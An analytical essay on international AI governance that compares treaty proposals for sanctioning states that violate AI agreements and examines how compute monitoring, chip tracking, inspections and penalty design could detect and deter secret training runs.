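A suspended state has less reason to leave an agreement if members also restrict trade with outsiders. A country that quits the Kimberley Process cannot sell rough diamonds to its participants, and the Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. CITES members may trade with a non-member only if it supplies comparable permits. A suspended state that wants the trade would therefore not regain it by leaving.

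## What do states owe each other on AI, and what would proposed treaties do to a violator?

An organisation can suspend a state only if the state has a vote, a market or some other benefit to lose. On artificial intelligence, governments outside the European Union have given one another almost no such benefits. Most of their agreements are voluntary, and the one broad treaty has no penalties. Researchers and campaigners have written most of the detailed plans for dealing with a violator, and they usually describe the heaviest penalty more fully than the steps before it.

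### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the European Union.

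A government that joins the convention must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have a system for assessing and reducing risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban. The duty is looser for other private companies, whose risks the government must address either by applying the convention's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration.

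The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore let a company train a very dangerous model and arguably not breach the convention until the company released it.

Each party to the convention reports to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have an independent body at home to oversee compliance. If one government thinks another has broken the convention, the two negotiate, and the Conference can make recommendations or help them reach a friendly settlement. If the talks fail, nothing further happens, because the convention has no inspectors and no provision for publicly listing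 violators or taking away their rights as members. Someone whose rights an AI system has violated may still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights and only against a state that belongs to it.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. That had not happened by the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures.

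### Duties inside the European Union

The governments of the European Union owe one another much more. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates companies, but it also gives member states duties. By 2 August 2025 each government had to name the authorities that would supervise AI products on its market and oversee the bodies that certify them. Each government must give those authorities enough money and expert staff, and report on their resources every two years to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must also set penalties for companies, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst offences.

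Under the Act, the Commission itself supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so national governments have few duties in this area that they could neglect.

If a government fails in its duties, the Commission can start an infringement procedure. It sends a letter of formal notice, usually allowing two months for a reply, and then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the breach. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The first judgment would normally only declare the breach. The Court can fine a government at that stage for failing to turn an EU directive into national law, but the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly. To obtain a fine, the Commission would have to return to the Court and show that the government had not complied with the first judgment.

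These are fully graduated sanctions, and the Court does use the last step, a fine. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring a 2020 judgment about asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds the country was owed. The Court sets such fines according to how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and what the country can afford.

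The procedure is slow, however. Three and a half years passed between the two Hungarian judgments, and the Commission had spent years on the case before the first. A government that only wanted to delay supervising AI for a few years could probably do so without paying anything.

### Pledges and calls

Other governments can fall back on general international law. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled against Albania after British warships struck mines in its waters. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. If a state knowingly tolerated an AI-assisted cyberattack launched from its territory, the country harmed could demand compensation and take proportionate countermeasures, such as withholding a benefit it owed that state under a trade agreement. But it would first have to prove what the state knew, and the rule gives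 little guidance on how carefully a government should supervise an AI company that has not yet harmed anyone.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signatory could delay testing for years without clearly violating the agreement. The United States and China did not sign.

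Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In 2025, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI to inform governments and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance for them to exchange views, but neither can impose a duty on them.

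China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government suggested that city for the headquarters. China presented the organisation as a way to share technology, help developing countries and bring national rules closer together. Its stated aims did not include checking whether members kept their promises. They do give states reasons to join, and if the organisation distributed real benefits, it could later withhold them.

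The United States has focused on its companies. In September 2026, the White House reached an accord with AI developers that includes independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) points out that the accord does not compel companies to adopt these measures. A company's pledge to its own government also does not create a duty between states.

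Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI, the most capable models, can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Such checks could show whether a state had kept its promises, but a treaty would still have to settle what should happen if it had not.

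### Losing access to the market

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to the aviation and money laundering systems. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, much as ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. A country would earn its certificate by adopting the international standards in its laws and showing that its regulator could enforce them. The plan covers only civilian AI, and Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to come more slowly.

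One proposal outlines possible standards under which governments would license three activities. Developers would need a licence to develop or release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that much. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to anyone without a licence.

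Certified countries would refuse goods made with any AI from an uncertified country, so the ban could cover a car that engineers designed with the help of an unapproved model. Certified countries could also refuse to sell AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Each government would put these restrictions into its own law, and the IAIO could make this a condition of certification. This would reverse the usual free-rider problem, because a government would have to make a political effort to avoid punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version could unravel if a large market left, because other countries might then stop requiring the restrictions.

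They support the trade link with a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified applies here too, since governments may accept trade penalties mainly in agreements they already expect to keep.

Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, leaving only the legal penalties to their governments. This would make them less likely to lose their certificates for lack of capacity. Leading countries would monitor their own companies, so that foreign inspectors did not learn how to build the most advanced models. The IAIO would then judge those countries largely on information from their own regulators. It could also track who owns AI chips as a second source of information.

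*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) relies on a similar penalty but starts with a smaller group. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. Their leverage comes from hardware, as O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

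The organisation's own experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and the most powerful governments would use intelligence, police work and diplomacy to find failings. A country that did not comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe does not explain who would vote on expulsion or by what majority, though he suggests that members might want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of stronger members.

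The benefits he proposes, such as cheap access to advanced models, computing capacity and cash, would give poorer members more to lose. He warns that they could also make cheating easier if a country could leave the agreement with shared chips or a copy of a model. Subsidised access would avoid this problem if the organisation could switch it off, but cash already paid would not.

### Force as the last resort

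The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, goes much further. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters stress that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration.

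The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and forbids every party to develop it. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, the draft also bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by anyone. Governments would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. They would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities the agency could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

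A 15-member Executive Council would judge violations. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it, but no veto. A majority could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, a much stricter rule than the IAEA's for special inspections. The inspected state could still cause some delay because it would have to approve the inspectors, but the agency would keep lists of inspectors who were already approved.

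A government that suspected another of a breach would notify it and the Council. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that did not settle the matter, the accuser could take it to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring or limits on AI work, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

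Under the proposed treaty, any single party can act against a member or non-member if it has credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. Its actions can include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The party does not need prior approval from the treaty's Council, but the action must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, the party must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The treaty's Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a party that misused the power. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

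The draft treaty presumes that any developer that exceeds the training limits without the agency's permission is aiming for superintelligence. A training run slightly over the limit could therefore meet the main condition for an attack, and only the tests of necessity and proportionality could then rule one out. In a case of urgent risk, the agency's head could also change the limits immediately for 30 days, so a run could become illegal after it started.

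Under the draft treaty, non-members would have no right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and parties could use force against them on the same grounds as against each other. A treaty cannot normally create duties for a state that has not joined it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many governments and lawyers do not think that right extends to striking a threat that has yet to materialise.

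Withdrawing would not do much to protect a violator either. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them to the agency's control. It could still be attacked after it left. These terms are much harder than those North Korea faced, but a government that intended to cheat might refuse to comply, leaving the other parties with only sanctions or force. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal that draws on MIRI's research, likewise lists sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to violators.

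### Treaties without a penalty for the state

A treaty can cap computing without such powers. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for both military and civilian systems, and requires governments to regulate anything above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Each government would declare the locations of its large concentrations of advanced chips and test emergency plans for stopping a dangerous training run. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries had ratified it.

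Under Miotti's proposed treaty, a government that suspects an individual or group of developing highly dangerous AI must report the case to the UN Security Council. The treaty does not specify what the Council should do next, and any permanent member could veto a response. Governments would negotiate over disputes between themselves. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency to enforce the treaty, and penalties for states are left to those later talks. A state could withdraw on six months' notice.

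Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a treaty of their own. The proposals disagree widely on when rules should start to apply, with thresholds for regulating a model ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add one above which nobody could. The paper also covers sceptics, who think binding agreements are out of reach for now and would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards and voluntary bodies.

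The proposed treaty is "conditional" because it would stop development only if a model proved too risky. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it. If they found a model's risk unacceptable, member governments would have to make sure its developer paused work. The treaty should include the United States and China and should ideally cover military models.

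The trigger is therefore a judgement about a model, and it would depend on difficult tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods observes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by other researchers that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. If so, the institute that could oblige a government to stop its leading company might be part of that government. Scholefield and colleagues think institutes would need to recognise each other's results, but this would not solve the problem unless institutes could also challenge a result.

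Scholefield and colleagues give governments "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing a pause but set no consequence for a government that lets its company continue. Their review includes auditing, verification and incentives to join, but has no section on penalties. They consider sharing benefits and linking the treaty to trade the most promising incentives. Members could penalize a violator by withdrawing either one, but Scholefield and colleagues do not include this in their list of treaty provisions.

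### The steps that are missing

The table compares the five proposals. The last column lists what the drafters would have members do before they impose the heaviest penalty.

| Proposal | What triggers a response | Who decides | Heaviest penalty on a state | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Laws or supervision below the standard | The IAIO, with national trade laws | Import bans and loss of chips | Help for regulators |
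| O'Keefe | Non-compliance with the standards | Not specified | Expulsion and loss of frontier AI | Diplomatic efforts |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | A treaty violation, or evidence of work on superintelligence | The Council, or a single party for force | Military attack | Monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions |
| Miotti | Suspected development of dangerous AI | The Security Council | None set | None set |
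| Scholefield and colleagues | A model that institutes judge too risky | AI safety institutes | None set | A pause for the model |

Suppose a country's regulator has passed every required rule but failed to inspect one large data centre, which turns out to have been used to train an unlicensed model. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the country either keeps its certificate or loses it. They do not describe a formal warning, a deadline for fixing the problem, or a restriction on only the data centre or company concerned. The FATF and ICAO, by contrast, both give a country time to correct its faults before they list it or warn the public.

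O'Keefe's proposal also sets no point at which private pressure ends and expulsion begins. Powerful members could privately press a violator to improve, as they do in other organisations, but the violator could not easily tell how close it was to losing its chips, and members would have to decide case by case.

The draft treaty on superintelligence names more intermediate measures than the others, but it does not put them in order. The Council could start with extra monitoring or go straight to recommending an attack. The treaty does not specify which violations deserve which response, or provide for a harsher response to a second breach. It sets no time limits for the milder measures that should come before force, and a party can skip them if it considers the situation an emergency.

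The drafters require an attack to stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips involved. The attacking country must publish its conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security permits. There is no similar rule for ending sanctions or returning surrendered hardware. A country that lost its certificate under Trager and colleagues' proposal could presumably apply for a new one, and an expelled member of O'Keefe's group might ask to rejoin, but neither proposal specifies what the country would have to show or how soon others would have to resume trade with it.

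## How should sanctions work when violations are hard to see?

Even the mildest penalty for breaking an AI treaty has to wait until someone notices the breach. Anyone can find out whether a government has passed an AI safety law it promised, but other governments may have almost no way to tell whether a laboratory on that government's territory is secretly training a model it promised to forbid. A penalty that would get a government to pass the law might therefore do nothing to deter the secret training.

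### What an outsider can check

The easiest duties to check are the kind the FATF and ICAO already examine. Laws are public, and visiting experts can count a regulator's inspectors, read its budget and question its staff. Incident reporting is a little harder to check because, although other governments can see whether reports arrive, a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported what did.

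The table lists duties from easiest to hardest. The model weights in the last row are the numbers that store what a model has learned.

| Duty of the state | What outsiders can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | The text | Whether officials apply it |
| Staff a regulator | Budget, posts and inspection records | Leniency towards favoured companies |
| Report serious incidents | The reports that arrive | Incidents that nobody reports |
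| Declare large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | Small or disguised sites |
| Account for AI chips | Production and sales records | Resold or smuggled chips |
| Keep training within agreed limits | Little without access to the data centre | Undeclared work on known chips |
| Restrict a laboratory's internal use of a model | Little without access to staff or records | Most of it |
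| Stop anyone copying a model's weights | A leaked copy, once someone finds it | Copies kept secret |

Governments often accept weak checks even on weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, sorted 128 arms control treaties by their level of oversight. Under the strongest treaties, an independent body verifies what states report, while under weaker ones states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The treaties provide no oversight for 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate.

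### Finding data centres and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Analysts at the research group Epoch AI search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, and compare the results with building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, but the method also works where companies reveal less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The images often do not show who is using a site.

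Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that small sites are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

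A container holding a hundred H100 chips could be used to break a treaty. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations a second, so a hundred of them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four months. The draft treaty on superintelligence would ban any training run larger than that. Outsiders would have to learn of the run from people or sales records, because they couldn't detect it from the container itself.

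Counting chips is a more promising approach, since few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

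### Inside a known data centre

Knowing where AI chips are does not show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for one country to check large-scale AI work in another: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

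The sensors would let inspectors account for computing power much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Inspectors would measure how long the chips ran, estimate how much computing they did, and subtract the work the operator declared. Any remainder might be a secret training run.

How much computing seems to be missing depends on how efficiently the inspectors assume the chips ran. If they assume half of peak speed but an honest operator manages only 35 per cent, almost a third of the expected computing will seem to be missing. If they assume 35 per cent to avoid such false alarms, an operator that reaches half of peak speed can hide 30 per cent of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest operators technical help to reach the higher speed.

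Checking how a laboratory uses a model internally is harder still. A company might use an unreleased model for its own research, on the same chips that serve its customers. To check this, inspectors would need records of what people asked the model and what it produced, which can contain medical data, trade secrets or state secrets.

Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks. It does not help with copied model weights, because the original file stays in place. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte drive, which cost about $90 in 2024, could hold fourteen copies.

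Research into better training methods would be the hardest for inspectors to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes more chips and is easier to notice.

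### How ready are the tools?

By 2026 researchers had a good list of possible tools for detecting violations, but few that a suspicious government could rely on. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until engineers solve many problems. Much work remains, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

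Human inspectors could start work before better verification technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data centre staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible at sites a government has declared, but inspectors cannot monitor data centres they don't know about.

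Whistleblowers can reveal hidden sites as well as false declarations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, much as Castellón's irrigators rewarded accusers, and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Someone who reports a secret state project would run far greater risks than someone who reports a bank. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments regularly send all the relevant employees to an office that inspectors control, so that nobody watching can tell who reported something. A government could still choose a small, loyal team and tell most of its members only part of the plan.

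Researchers have given much less thought to responding to violations than to finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to later work.

### Why civilian technology resists inspection

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and asked why governments managed to limit some but not others. They point to how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and to how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors checking one thing may learn about many others.

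The same nuclear plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's other forces. Limits on anti-satellite weapons are harder to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly discussed such limits in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons, and an inspection close enough to rule that out would also have exposed the spy satellites on which both militaries depended. The talks failed, although the same governments signed missile treaties that let inspectors into each other's bases.

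Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect military AI to fall into it. They recommend agreements about how states use AI rather than what they possess, and admit that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

Their forecast seems too gloomy for large training runs, which need visible buildings and chips from a few suppliers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places training clusters between missile silos and biology laboratories. But their argument fully applies to what happens inside the buildings, where one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces in the same week.

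Past treaties give some guidance about who should inspect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed the Alva Myrdal Centre's records of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, an international body inspected in 47 per cent of cases, and such bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

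*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 treaties. It found that international bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, in which inspectors respond to a suspicion. But a right to inspect on suspicion is of little use if no government will invoke it. Scher notes that nobody has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to a short-notice challenge inspection, which the accused state may not refuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to reluctance to accuse a country with a powerful protector, and propose that unusual readings from computing monitors trigger an inspection automatically.

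They also list differences between AI and weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn several times as much. AI changes within months, so inspection rules would need constant revision.

### Limits that go out of date

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same results with less computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

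These figures measure the cost of using a model, not training one, so they do not show how quickly a limit on training compute becomes ineffective. But some of the same improvements also reduce the computing needed for training. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a developer could match GPT-4 within three years while staying under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4's training used. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question.

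Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. From space, they can find 10,000 chips but cannot reliably find 1,000. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Sanctions tied to a fixed limit would eventually punish breaches that no longer matter or miss those that do.

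### How large must the penalty be?

A government deciding whether to cheat can compare what it would gain with what it risks. In the simplest model, cheating does not pay if

$$p \times P \times d > G$$

Here $G$ is the gain, $p$ is the chance of detection and $P$ is the penalty. The factor $d$ adjusts for delay. It equals 1 if the penalty is immediate and falls the longer the penalty is delayed, because governments care less about later penalties.

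The table gives the penalty needed to deter a violation worth 10 units. In the third column, the penalty arrives three years late and the government discounts the future by 20 per cent a year. The IAEA's Board took roughly three years to find Iran in non-compliance after the country's secret plants came to light in 2002. In the last column, the penalty is immediate and the offender also loses everything it gained.

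| Chance of detection | Immediate penalty | Penalty after three years | Immediate penalty, gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 33 | 7 |
| 30% | 33 | 65 | 23 |
| 10% | 100 | 195 | 90 |

For duties that outsiders can check, a modest penalty is enough. If inspectors are nearly certain to notice that a country has no AI regulator, the penalty need only be slightly larger than what the country saves by not having one. For a secret training run with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain. Other governments may be unwilling to impose a penalty that large, and the offender may not believe they will.

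Stopping a violation early also helps, because a state that loses its new model when inspectors catch it has gained nothing. Daley says that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. But the table shows that taking away the gain lowers the necessary penalty by more than half when detection is likely and by only a tenth when it is not, because a state that expects to escape detection worries little about what it would lose.

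Long violations are easier to deter than short ones. A 10 per cent chance of detection each year adds up to 41 per cent over five years, if each year's chance is independent. Deterring a five-year secret programme worth 10 units would therefore take a penalty of about 24 units. A four-month training run gives inspectors much less time to detect it.

The model has limits. Nobody can measure the chance of detection directly, because inspectors have no record of the violations they miss. Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection that a government believes it faces, which may differ from the actual chance. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance over other countries, as Daley considers possible, no realistic penalty would outweigh that gain.

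Penalties for individuals may deter some people whom penalties for states do not. Scher guesses that if governments made certain AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Such laws would have little effect on a project run by the government itself.

### What does an alarm prove?

Inspectors looking for a forbidden model will usually have only indirect evidence, such as an odd power reading, a gap in the chip records or a tip from an employee, and any of these might have an innocent explanation.

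Suppose that 5 per cent of states cheat, and that a test flags 60 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest states. Among 1,000 states, the test would flag 30 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states. Only 30 of the 125 flagged states, or 24 per cent, would be cheating. Most of the alarms would be false because honest states far outnumber cheats, even though the test is six times as likely to flag a given cheat as a given honest state.

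Further independent tests of the same quality quickly change these results. The last column shows the penalty needed to deter a violation worth 10 units if states are punished only after that many flags.

| Flags in a row | Chance that the state is cheating | Share of cheats with that many flags | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24% | 60% | 17 |
| Two | 65% | 36% | 28 |
| Three | 92% | 22% | 46 |

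Punishing states after one flag would penalize three honest states for every violator. If punishment required three flags, most of the states punished would be violators, but nearly four in five violators would escape, so the penalty would have to be almost three times as heavy to deter cheating equally well.

Using the first flag to trigger a better test instead of a penalty avoids much of this trade-off. Suppose the flag leads to an on-site inspection that catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of the honest states it examines. Inspectors would visit 125 of the 1,000 states and find against 27 cheats and, on average, about one honest state. The chance that a condemned state was guilty would be 97 per cent, and 54 per cent of all cheats would face punishment.

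This is a strong reason to use the early steps to gather evidence and only the later ones to punish. The early steps must also do little harm to honest states, because most of the states that go through them will be honest. If an inquiry alone made banks or chip suppliers leave, as can happen after an FATF listing, the 95 wrongly flagged states would suffer a penalty before anyone had looked at the evidence.

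Baker and colleagues outline a series of steps for responding to a suspected violation. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the particular site or activity more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres while they investigate. The pause would be expensive for an honest state, but it would stop any violation at those sites. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties where the evidence stays ambiguous, so that a state cannot avoid punishment by committing a series of small, doubtful breaches.

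The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. But satellite images and electricity records could both lead inspectors to mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a secret data centre, because it has the same cooling equipment and steady demand for power. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. If 80 per cent of flagged cheats and 70 per cent of wrongly flagged honest states also failed the second test, a second flag would raise the chance of guilt from 24 per cent to only 27 per cent, instead of 65.

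Inspectors who already have a picture of a building should prefer a different kind of evidence, such as chip sales or a witness, to another picture of it. Governments should also check whether several intelligence reports come from one informant. Several tests can also miss a violation for the same reason. For example, a state that has bribed the staff who maintain the sensors may defeat every test that relies on those sensors.

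People can also honestly disagree about the same alarm. A rival that thinks 20 per cent of states like the accused cheat would put the chance of guilt after one alarm at 60 per cent, while an ally that thinks 1 per cent cheat would put it at 6 per cent. After three independent alarms, their estimates would be 98 and 69 per cent. More evidence makes them more likely to vote the same way, even if they never agree about the state's character.

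### Why some innocent states pay

Even with careful inspections, some states that follow the rules will appear to have broken them. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) why a system of cooperation may have to punish anyway. They modelled companies that secretly agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each company sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone cheats and when demand is weak.

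In the model, the companies respond to any price below a certain level by producing more for a fixed time, which hurts them all, and then return to the agreement. If the punishment is severe enough, no company cheats, so every price war is the result of weak demand. The companies know this but still have to carry out the punishment, because if they excused low prices whenever weak demand might be the cause, each would start to cheat and blame demand.

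The lesson also applies to states, though penalties can be better targeted. Companies cannot tell from a low price which of them cheated, so all of them suffer, whereas inspectors can usually tell which state set off an alarm. But a state that expects to be penalised even when it complies has less reason to comply. In the example above, a penalty after one flag would fall on 60 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest states. Complying lowers the risk by only 50 percentage points, so deterring a gain of 10 takes a penalty of 20, rather than the 17 that would be enough if honest states were never flagged. Each honest state would lose an average of 2 units every time inspectors tested it.

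With an on-site inspection before any penalty, the necessary penalty would be about 19, nearly the same as without one, but the average loss to an honest state would fall to about 0.02, plus the cost of the inspections. Investigating first therefore removes almost all of the harm to innocent states and hardly weakens deterrence. Some harm remains because the rule cannot excuse every state that claims an accident, or a cheat could always escape punishment by claiming one.

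Green and Porter's punishments also end after a fixed time without anyone having to prove innocence, which matters because an honest state may be unable to do so. But the companies in their model all see the same price and so know when to punish, an advantage governments lack. If only one government has the evidence and will not reveal its source, the others may not join the punishment.

### Refusing access

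Inspectors who cannot see a violation may still see that a state has refused them access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself or presume that it hides a violation. The IAEA's rule on cases it cannot verify works in a similar way. Refusal is almost certain to be detected, which solves the main problem in the deterrence condition.

The penalty for refusing inspection must be about as heavy as the penalty for the suspected violation. If it is much lighter, a guilty state will refuse and accept that penalty instead. British drink-driving law takes the same approach, so a driver who refuses a breath test without a good excuse faces penalties similar to those for failing one.

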